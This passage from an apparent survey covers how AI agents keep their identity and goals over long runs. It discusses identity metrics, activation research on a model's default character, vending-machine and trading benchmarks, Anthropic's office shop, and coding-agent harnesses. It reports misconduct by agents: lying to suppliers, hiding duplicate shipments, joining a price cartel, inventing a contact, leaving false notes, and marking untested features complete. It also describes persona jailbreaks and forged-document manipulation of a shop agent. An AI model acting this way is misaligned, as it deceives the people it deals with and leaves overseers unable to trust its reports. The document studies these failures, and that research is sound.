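| Bounded services | Mostly with people and institutions | The model can plan and check work without acting on its own | People may rely on bad advice |
| Cartesian agents | Split between the model and the runtime | Developers can add tools and inspect what passes between the two | Sensitivity to the scaffold, and errors that build up over long runs |
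| Integrated agents | Mostly in the learned model | Better recovery from disturbances | Harder to constrain or audit |

The table's advantages and risks are partly predictions, and the paper presents the division as a design choice rather than a verdict. It predicts that control will move into the model as developers train on multi-step tool tasks and sell the model and scaffold as a single product. Developers would then train the model to choose tools, decide when to stop and recover from errors, instead of engineering these behaviors into the scaffold. Agents might depend less on the details of their scaffolds, but operators would have fewer places to inspect or enforce a rule.

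## Three tests of whether an agent stays the same

Perrier and Bennett want operators to keep measuring how stable their agents are. Operators could do this by questioning the agent about itself, by checking which parts of its identity are in the model's input at each step, or by examining the activity inside the model.

### Asking the agent who it is

*Agent Identity Evals* turns the four conditions for agency into scores and adds a fifth for recovery. All five run from 0 to 1.

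- **Identifiability:** testers start the agent several times from the same prompt and ask who it is. The score is the share of answers that come close enough to one expected description.
- **Continuity:** within a single run, testers ask about things that came up earlier, such as an ID number the agent received at step 1. The score is the share of correct answers.
- **Consistency:** testers ask the same question in several wordings and count the pairs of answers that agree. With four wordings there are six pairs, so if one answer disagrees with the other three, the score is 0.5.
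- **Persistence:** testers ask the agent to describe its identity and goals in each of several sessions and compare neighbouring sessions.
- **Recovery:** testers disturb the agent, correct it, and measure how far its answers return towards the original.

The last two need a distance $d$ between texts. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and $d$ is small when two lists point in nearly the same direction. Let $\bar{d}$ be the average distance between the agent's descriptions of itself in neighbouring sessions, and $d_{\max}$ the largest distance between its descriptions in any two sessions. Persistence is then

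$$\mathcal{P} = 1-\frac{\bar{d}}{d_{\max}+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the descriptions are identical. Recovery after $k$ corrections is

$$R_k = 1-\frac{r_k}{r_0+\epsilon},$$

where $r_0$ is the distance between the agent's original answer and its answer after the disturbance, and $r_k$ is the distance that remains after the corrections. A negative result counts as 0. If the disturbance moves the answer 0.4 away from the original and the corrections bring it back to 0.1, recovery is about 0.75.

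The persistence formula has a serious flaw when there are only two sessions, as there were in the experiment. There is then only one distance, $d$, which is both the average and the largest, and the formula reduces to

$$\mathcal{P} = 1-\frac{d}{d+\epsilon} = \frac{\epsilon}{d+\epsilon}.$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001. Identical descriptions score 1, descriptions 0.01 apart score 0.09, and descriptions 0.1 apart score 0.01. An agent that describes the same goal in slightly different words therefore scores almost the same as one that has adopted a new goal.

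More sessions bring a different problem, because an agent that drifts steadily can score high. If its description moves the same distance in the same direction every session, each step over eleven sessions is a tenth of the total distance, and the agent scores 0.9. The longer it drifts, the closer its score gets to 1. An agent that flips between two descriptions scores about 0, even if they are nearly the same. Comparing every session with the first would expose the steady drift. The paper's plots do this for turns within a run, and in one of them the agent stays near its original description until about turn 11, then jumps away and remains there.

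An agent that behaved well can also score poorly on recovery. If it resists the disturbance, its answer barely changes, and ordinary rewording afterwards can make the final distance larger than the first, which gives a recovery of 0.

### What the answers showed

The agent in these experiments ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The same model wrote the agent's profile and the ideal plans for its planning tasks, and graded its attempts. Each of the five experiments focused on one score and then had the agent fill in a plan while GPT-3.5 Turbo inserted irrelevant text.

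In the persistence test, the agent was a "Strategic AI Consultant" that was given a main goal in the first session, such as expanding into a certain region. The researchers then reset it and began a second session, either with the original prompt alone or with notes retrieved from the first session. The sessions were simulated, with no days passing between them. In the recovery test, the agent was a "Data Privacy Guardian" that received a false instruction to collect users' email addresses for marketing, followed by a weak or a strong correction.

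| Experiment's focus | Identifiability | Continuity | Consistency | Persistence | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistency | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persistence | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recovery | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Identifiability was 0 in every experiment. The paper attributes this to the agent's failure to state its name and role reliably, but adds that a less strict score might give a different result. All 25 values are exactly 0 or 1, which is odd because the paper describes 30 to 50 trials per condition as typical, and averages over that many trials would usually fall in between.

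In the persistence experiment, the agent scored a perfect 1 both with and without retrieved notes. With the notes, however, it wrote worse plans, choosing less suitable tools and describing their use less well. The notes may have distracted the model, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. A perfect persistence score therefore doesn't show that an agent can make good use of what it remembers.

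The recovery results are hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself. Its table gives 0 for the recovery experiment, but its discussion reports that strong corrections "effectively restored" the score in that experiment. A paragraph later, the discussion reports that the agent planned well even when the recovery score indicated failure. These statements could refer to different corrections or sets of runs, but the paper doesn't specify. The paper also cites the persistence experiment as an example of perfect recovery, although the table gives 0 for that experiment too.

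*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) reports a related test on three GPT-5.6 models. Zhao and Zhao invented 16 identities, each with a name, a mission, a "parent" identity that came before it and a set way of addressing its collaborator. The scaffold loaded the identity from a file at the start of every conversation. When Zhao and Zhao asked directly for the name or the parent, the agents gave it in all 48 combinations of identity and model. When they asked the agents to introduce themselves in four sentences, covering who they were and where they came from, only 14 of the 48 answers contained the name and one contained the parent, while 39 contained the label of the software the agent was running in.

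In follow-up tests with one model, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Asking for each item by its exact description raised the number of introductions that included the name, parent and form of address from zero to seven out of eight. Replacing the software's label in the startup text raised the number that included the agent's own name from one to seven. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0 therefore probably doesn't carry over to current models, at least for direct questions, and a low identifiability score may partly reflect how the tester asked. Scores also depend on the grader. Claude Opus 5's average grade was 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the same answers, and the two gave identical grades only 48% of the time.

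### Having every part of an identity in view at once

An agent could answer every such question correctly and still act out of character. In their 2026 paper on time and identity, Perrier and Bennett argue that this can happen because the agent's role, goal and rules may each reach the model at some point but never all at once.

Perrier and Bennett split an agent's identity into ingredients and tie each to a condition that software can check. The ingredient "is named Alice" might require the word "Alice" in the system prompt, and "protects privacy" might require a certain setting to be on. An ingredient is active at a given step if its condition holds in a way that can affect the model's next output, so a rule in a memory file that the scaffold hasn't loaded is not active. One clause of the formal definition would count the rule as active because it is in the file, but the paper's example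 rules this out. An agent's account of itself can therefore be wrong without any intent to deceive. Perrier and Bennett imagine an agent that answers "I never store personal data" while its memory module saves every conversation to disk.

The test looks at windows of consecutive steps and distinguishes two conditions.

- **Occurrence:** every ingredient is active at some step in the window, though not necessarily the same step.
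- **Co-instantiation:** at one step or more in the window, all the ingredients are active together.

Co-instantiation implies occurrence. If all the ingredients are active at step 5, each of them occurs in any window that includes that step.

Occurrence does not imply co-instantiation, because two ingredients can both occur in a window without ever being active at the same step. In a window of two steps, for example, one ingredient may be active only at the first step and the other only at the second. Similarly, a shop that has a cashier only in the morning and goods only in the afternoon can't sell anything, even though it has both during the day.

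Each condition gives a score:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{weak}} = \text{share of windows with occurrence}, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{\text{strong}} = \text{share of windows with co-instantiation}.$$

The strong score can never exceed the weak one.

Suppose a database agent has the role of assistant to an engineer, the goal of cutting storage costs, and a rule against deleting customer records. The role is in context at every step, but the scaffold includes the goal only on odd steps and the rule only on even steps.

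| Step | Role | Goal | Rule | All three active? | All three active if the rule is always in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

Every two-step window contains all three ingredients, so the weak score is 1. No single step contains all three, so the strong score is 0. At steps 1 and 3, the model decides how to cut storage costs without the rule against deleting records.

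If an engineer pins the rule, so that the scaffold includes it in every input, the strong score rises to 1, because each two-step window has one odd step at which all three ingredients are active. The goal is still missing from the even steps, so only half of the single steps have all three.

That might only waste time. But if the engineer pins the goal instead, the strong score is also 1, and on every odd step the agent has its goal without the rule. The safer design and the more dangerous one therefore get the same score. Perrier and Bennett say that a safety rule has to be active when the agent chooses an action, and the score guarantees this only if each window is a single step. With one-step windows, both designs score 0.5. A tester could also check for the rule only at the steps where the agent can do damage.

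Under this framework, adding retrieved documents can lower the strong score, even though retrieval usually makes each ingredient more available. If a scaffold keeps a short statement of the agent's identity in every input, long retrieved passages may push part of that statement out of the context window. This might explain why retrieved notes coincided with worse plans in the earlier experiment, although nobody logged the ingredients there. The number of tokens reserved for ingredients also limits how many a step can hold. If each ingredient needs at least 500 tokens and the scaffold reserves 2,000, a step can hold at most four. This limit rarely matters for a few short rules in a modern context window.

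Another result limits how much prompting can correct. If an agent has drifted on four ingredients, and one of them is a tool permission that no prompt can change, its recovery can be at most about three quarters, however convincingly it restates its original role.

Perrier and Bennett define the scores and give a procedure for computing them from a scaffold's logs, but they leave measurements on real agents to future work.

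### When the text is present but the model ignores it

Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that an ingredient can be "present but effectively ignored". Searching the input for the right words can't detect this.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, examined an agent named Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and chatted with its user on Discord. Scheduled automatic messages, called heartbeats, prompted it to check for new tasks. One day in February 2026, the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and denying that it had access to Discord.

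The cause was in the scaffold, which put Paul's description in the system prompt when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. The conversation history, in which the agent had been speaking as Paul, was still there. Fraile Navarro varied whether the scaffold repeated the description. When it did so on every turn, the agent showed no sign of the failure in any of the 20 sessions. When it didn't, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions, including all ten with only one heartbeat. Restoring the description fixed the problem in all ten sessions tested.

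The history did have some influence. The agent remained Paul in all 20 sessions when a conversation with a person, full of references to Paul, came just before the description disappeared. Fraile Navarro can't fully separate the effect of automation from the effect of heartbeats containing little about Paul. The study also covers only one model and one kind of failure.

An agent could also seem to recover when it hadn't. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, it resumed ordinary conversation after the user objected. Fraile Navarro asked the agents in a larger set of such recoveries, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul. The others identified themselves as Claude and used "Paul" at most as a label. By comparison, all 17 agents whose scaffold had kept repeating the description answered as Paul. These figures use categories that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed.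 The original categories gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

The result partly supports the cruder test. A direct question about identity exposed the change, whereas a search of the whole context would have found Paul's name and casual conversation would have raised no suspicion. Checking only the system prompt would also have caught the change if the tester had known to look there.

### Locating the default character inside a model

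When Paul's description disappeared, the agent fell back on Claude, the character that Anthropic trains its models to play. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of default character in the activations of three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while processing text.

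They first had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and trickster. Five prompts per role and 240 questions gave 1,200 responses for each. Another model removed the responses that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest, which gave a typical set of numbers for each role. They did the same for the model's normal behaviour as an assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the assistant's average and the average of all the fully played roles:

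$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

A response's position on this axis shows how closely the model's activity resembles its default character. A separate analysis of the main way the roles differ found nearly the same direction in all three models. The assistant was close to one end, near the consultants and reviewers, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues pushed the model's activations along it while the model was answering. Qwen normally still gave its name as Qwen when prompted to act as a debugger, but when pushed away from the assistant end, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. In models with no assistant training, the same direction favours helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. The default character therefore seems to come from training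 that builds on characters the model had already learned from human writing.

### When conversations moved away from it

Lu and colleagues next had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant end throughout the coding conversations and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept a model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away.

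The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So a reply's position seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written and little on earlier turns, though each message is itself shaped by the conversation before it. A model can also return to the assistant's range after leaving it. After a prompt had turned Qwen into a broker of insider information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back, and it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

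Distance from the default character is a warning sign but isn't itself harmful. The researchers gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Near the assistant end, harmful replies were very rare. But the "angel" and "demon" roles lay about equally far from that end, and only the demon was especially dangerous.

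### Limiting the movement

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position $\tau$ on the axis and corrected any activation $h$ that fell below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0).$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ on the axis, with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 5, the correction adds 2 along the axis to a position of 3 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged. They call this activation capping, although it sets a minimum. The best setting put the minimum at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded responses and applied the correction in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

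They tested it on jailbreaks that instruct the model to adopt a harmful character. Without the floor, these produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. The floor reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Roughly a quarter to a third of the jailbreaks still worked. The researchers chose the setting using these same tests, so the figures may slightly overstate the benefit.

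The floor also helped in conversations without a jailbreak. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of machine mind and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen encouraged the belief and called the user a "pioneer". When the researchers replayed the same messages with the floor in place, Qwen hedged its claims and steered the user towards healthier behaviour.

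These models were much weaker than the best of their time, none used reasoning, and the users were simulated. A single line probably also misses part of the default character. Most importantly, the tests involved chatbots without tools, files or tasks lasting several days, so the finding that coding conversations stay in character doesn't show that a coding agent will keep to its instructions.

### What each test would notice

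The three tests would give different results for the same change in an agent. Some of these entries are inferences, because nobody has run all three tests on one system.

| What changes | Questions to the agent | Ingredients in the context | Position on the Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction deletes "leave the test file alone" | Noticed if someone asks about the rule | Noticed if the tester listed the rule | Probably missed |
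| The rule is in context, but the agent edits the file anyway | Missed if the agent can still recite the rule | Missed | Probably missed |
| A chatbot leaves its default character in an emotional conversation | Sometimes noticed | Missed if the instructions are still in context | Noticed in the three models tested |
| Paul becomes Claude while Paul's name remains in the history | Noticed by a direct question | Depends on which part of the input the tester checks | Probably looks like an improvement |

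The last entry shows a limit of the axis, which measures closeness to the model's default character even when an operator has assigned the agent a different one. A floor on the axis could conceivably make it harder for an agent to remain Paul. Conversely, an agent that forgets its rules in the middle of a coding job may still be a typical assistant.

The tests also need different kinds of access. Asking an agent questions requires only a conversation with it. Checking the ingredients requires the scaffold's logs, and reading activations requires access to the model's internals, which customers of the commercial developers don't have. A high score can also have a simple explanation. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) tries another measure of identity on an agent called Ada, whose scaffold inserts the same identity document into every session. If Ada describes itself the same way each time, that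 may be mostly because of the document.

None of the three tests would reliably catch an agent that knows the rule, has it in context, sounds like itself and edits the test file anyway. A tester has to compare the file before and after the run to catch that. Drift from an assigned goal likewise shows up most clearly in what an agent does over a long run.

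## Agents given one business goal over a long run

Running a business is a convenient test for drift, because the goal fits in one sentence and the accounts roughly show whether the agent is still pursuing it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) put agents in charge of a simulated vending machine for months of simulated time. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI agents and later helped Anthropic try the same thing with a real shop.

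### A simulated vending machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the vending machine at its location. It has to find wholesalers with a search engine, order by email, wait a few days for delivery, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real product information, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weekday, weather and product variety. A second agent follows the first agent's written instructions to do physical jobs, such as moving stock into the machine.

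None of these steps is hard, but the length of the run makes the task difficult. A run can last 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, while the model is given only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it has a scratchpad and two databases. The rest of the scaffold is a basic tool-use loop that tells the agent to continue whenever it replies without using a tool.

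Each model had five runs, and the results varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Its net worth grew in only three of the five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.

Most failures began when the agent told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email. The goods arrived later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again that evening, but one Sonnet agent decided that the business had failed, announced its closure, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. When the scaffold prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and the case was now a law enforcement matter. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent threatened its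 supplier with legal action every day, shortening the deadline from 30 days to one second. For about 1,300 messages, an o3-mini agent wrote out the names of its tools instead of calling them.

Agents could recover, but rarely did. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent gave up early and started writing a story about a listless agent with nothing to do. In the story, the agent checked its inbox and noticed the date on a delivery email. The real agent then restocked the machine and made some sales.

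### Did the agents fail because their memory was full?

Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its 30,000-token window filled. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102 on average, 51 days after its window filled. Gemini 2.0 Pro's sales stopped on day 25, long before its window would have filled. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two days was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one.

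They conclude that memory limits don't cause the breakdowns. Sonnet's input had stopped growing weeks before it failed, which is convincing evidence that the growing input wasn't the cause. The case is weaker against the idea that the agent lost information it needed. Once the context window is full, the oldest text drops out at every step, so a crucial message might drop out on day 50 or on day 100. Averages across nine models can't show whether this caused the failures. Still, the typical failure involved a recent email that the agent had misread, so lost text is probably not the main explanation. More storage might not have helped either, since Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day and never read one back.

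### What has changed with later models

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, deliveries can be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and is told explicitly in its prompt that only the final bank balance counts. The scores below are averages over five or six runs. Most are from the leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the Gemini figure is from Futurism.

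| Model | Average balance after one year |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

The top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the first version every model's activity dropped sharply after about 120 days. Better notes and clearer instructions may explain part of that change, but they can't explain the differences between models in the table, which all had the same task and tools. This is good evidence that better models can pursue a stated goal for longer without a more elaborate scaffold. It doesn't show whether the steadiness emerged or came from training on long tasks.

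An agent can work steadily toward a goal without being skilled at achieving it. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score.

Pursuing one goal over a long run doesn't ensure that an agent behaves well. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these lower figures were its old distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide them. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning showed that it had invented the number. GPT-6 Astra never lied and still earned the most, so the goal didn't require lying. Conduct also differed between versions of the same model. When several agents ran competing machines, Opus 5 proposed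 or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, points out that a final balance can also mislead because it reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money, three models each started five online businesses. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each business had $1,000, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, having spent little on advertising and made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked lower, with an average loss of about $203, although its businesses made 11 sales. The 77-hour run was also too short to show much about whether either agent would have persisted.

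### A real shop, first phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and used Slack to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also played the wholesaler.

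Claudius was instructed to make a profit, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become a craze in the office, for less than it had paid. Employees talked it into one discount after another. When one of them pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the employee discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

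On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. No such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius began emailing Anthropic's security team.

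Claudius used the date, April Fools' Day, to explain why it had believed it was human. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff said someone had modified it to believe this as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its customers and went back to running the shop as an AI.

Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. A missing description had made the agent Paul revert to being Claude, but that seems an unlikely cause here because Claudius's system prompt described it as a digital agent. Claudius did return to its old behaviour, but nobody had designed the recovery, it depended on the date, and it left a false record in the notes that the agent could read at later steps.

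### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a second phase with newer models and a larger scaffold. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the shop expanded to New York and London.

| Change | Part of the system | Effect, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Model | No separate estimate |
| An inventory list showing what each item had cost, a web browser, customer records, and payment links for collecting money before ordering | Scaffold | The product research tools helped a lot |
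| An instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request | Scaffold | Among the most effective changes; prices and waiting times rose but became realistic |
| A supervising agent, Seymour Cash, that set sales targets and approved spending | Scaffold | Little help, and possibly a hindrance |
| A separate agent for custom T-shirts and other merchandise | Scaffold | Successful, partly because each agent had a clear role |
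| Firmer prompts | Scaffold | Fewer unwise discounts |

After the supervisor was added, discounts fell by about 80%. But the supervisor approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and congratulated each other on "eternal transcendence", much as copies of Claude Opus 4 did when Anthropic connected them to each other for its system card.

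Anthropic introduced the new model and the new scaffold together and kept adjusting the set-up throughout. The customers, who were employees, also grew tired of asking for discounts. Separating the causes would require running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, and Anthropic reports neither comparison.

Some inferences are still reasonable. Showing the agent what it paid for each item makes it easier for any model to avoid selling at a loss, so the scaffold very likely accounts for part of that improvement. The model could easily account for much of the rest, since models with the same tools score very differently on Vending-Bench 2. The supervisor ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared its blind spots, which suggests that a second copy of a model can't be relied on to supply judgement that the first one lacks. The eagerness to please lasted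 through three models and a rebuilt scaffold, so it probably comes from training, and Anthropic suspects the training to be helpful.

The shop remained easy to manipulate. An employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the supervising agent, and Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member, Mihir, was the new chief executive. Anthropic's staff had to step in. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters later got a vending machine agent to give away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. By the Journal's account, one reporter presented forged board documents that suspended all profit-making.

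### Measuring drift in a trading simulation

In the shop, bad judgement and a change of goal can look alike. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a test in which different goals require different purchases. The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional firm, Apex Capital, and each step is one quarter of trading. Its system prompt sets one of two goals, either maximizing profits or minimizing the emissions of the companies it invests in, and a different group of stocks suits each goal.

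The pressure to change goals comes from news about successful competitors and from emails in which clients or colleagues complain about the strategy. No message orders the agent to change its goal. In some runs the prompt also tells the agent to pursue the other goal first, as a temporary means to the real one, and to switch back once the fund reaches a certain size. These runs test whether the agent keeps pursuing the temporary goal after it should have switched back.

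Let $\phi_e$ be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into the right stocks during the test, and $\phi_b$ the share in an undisturbed baseline run. Drift through action is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e).$$

If the agent invests 80% correctly in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. A second score, for inaction, measures how much of the portfolio is still in the wrong stocks at the end, compared with the baseline. Both scores replace negative results with 0, so chance variation alone can push an average slightly above zero. Arike and colleagues averaged over 20 runs.

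With a prompt that only stated the goal of maximizing profits, all four models drifted under pressure. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9. Adding that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift. Even with that prompt, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing a temporary goal. Sonnet still returned to its real goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs with a temporary goal, it never bought the wrong stocks afterwards, but in the hardest runs it failed to sell a few it already held. The other models were also worse at selling old holdings than at buying correctly.

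### Copying the past

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift only because the instruction is far back in the input. They replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, and in most cases drift fell well below its earlier level. They also kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's past replies with random text. Agents did worse when the input contained more of these altered exchanges, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. In the ordinary runs, that earlier behaviour was dozens of purchases for the temporary goal.

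The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, as the researchers say, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The random-text test is also flawed, because an agent that copies gibberish can't call its tools and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found stronger evidence with newer models. It measured drift from the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent could return to zero drift by correcting its holdings. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed practically no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini continued in the wrong direction. Sonnet and Gemini with reasoning enabled usually identified the right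 goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the right goal.

In a longer test, models inherited a 32-step temporary phase and the drift that followed. As before, most recognized that the goal was now profit but only partly acted on it, investing new money accordingly while leaving the old holdings in place. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

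A model's history of pursuing one goal could even outweigh a new instruction. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen and the standard version of Sonnet kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with reasoning enabled switched to the new goal. An observer who didn't know about the new prompt might have praised the first two for persistence.

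The models date from 2025, and each experiment had ten runs. In a second simulation, of a hospital emergency room, results depended heavily on the setting. Current models may resist inherited drift better. But a model that never drifts when it starts fresh can still drift when it continues another agent's work, and testing only fresh agents would miss this.

### Forgetting, not acting, and replacing

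An agent can forget its goal, remember it without acting on it, or replace it with another. A tester can often tell these failures apart by asking the agent for its goal and comparing the answer with its actions.

The agents in these experiments forgot small things, such as orders they had placed. Forgetting the goal was not the main problem, probably because the system prompt stated it. Including the goal in every input guards against forgetting it.

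Claudius remembered its goal and agreed that its discounts made little sense, but kept offering them. Sonnet 4.5 could identify the right goal and still hold the wrong stocks. In a version of Vending-Bench without the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day. An agent could score perfectly on identity in all these cases. Repeating the goal adds little when the agent can already identify it. Required procedures are more promising, such as the price check in the second phase of Project Vend or a rule that the agent review all its holdings after its goal changes.

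A replaced goal is harder to notice because the agent's reports and actions can agree. When Arike and colleagues combined pressure with a temporary goal and asked the agents at the end what they were pursuing, GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in most runs. Sonnet's statements and trades both matched the original goal. The vending agent that declared its business a law enforcement matter was also consistent, for hundreds of messages. To detect a replaced goal, the operator needs a copy of the original that the agent can't edit and a rule about who may change the goal. If the new goal came from earlier behaviour in the transcript, starting a fresh run with the original instruction may be safer than adding another correction to the same transcript.

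## How coding agents are built to work for days

Starting a fresh run frees an agent from its own bad habits but also leaves it with no knowledge of the work so far. On software projects that take days, fresh runs are unavoidable because the work fills the context window many times over. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares such a project to one staffed by engineers working in shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

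### What a plain loop got wrong

Anthropic's engineers first ran Claude in a loop across many context windows and gave it a short request, such as building a clone of claude.ai. The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context partway through, leaving half-built features and no notes on them for the next session. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see how much already existed and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as complete without checking that they worked for a user.

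Anthropic's solution gives the first session a different prompt from all the others. The agent in that session, called the initializer, prepares files and scripts for the coding agent that runs in every later session. The initializer doesn't build any of the app.

| Failure | What the scaffold provides |
|---|---|
| The agent attempts everything at once | An instruction to build one feature per session |
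| A new session has to work out what happened before | A progress file, and a version history in git, a program that records each saved change to the code |
| A new session declares the project finished | A list of features, each marked as failing until the agent has tested it |
| The code passes its own tests but fails for a user | A tool that operates the app in a real browser |
| New work hides an existing fault | A script that starts the app, and a quick check before each session's work |

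According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features. The coding agent may change only the field that records whether each feature passes. In a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), Anthropic staff said they stored the list as JSON, a format that labels each piece of data, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

### One session from start to handover

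Suppose the clone is half finished and the next feature to add is renaming a conversation. The feature is invented, but the order of the steps follows a summary in Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*.

1. The agent confirms which folder it is in, then reads the progress file and the git log.
2. It reads the feature list and picks the most important feature that still fails, which is renaming.
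3. It runs the set-up script to start the app and checks that a user can still send a message. If the last session broke this, the agent repairs it first.
4. It writes the code for renaming.
5. It opens the app in the automated browser, renames a conversation and confirms that the new name appears.
6. It saves the change in git, marks the feature as passing and adds a note to the progress file.

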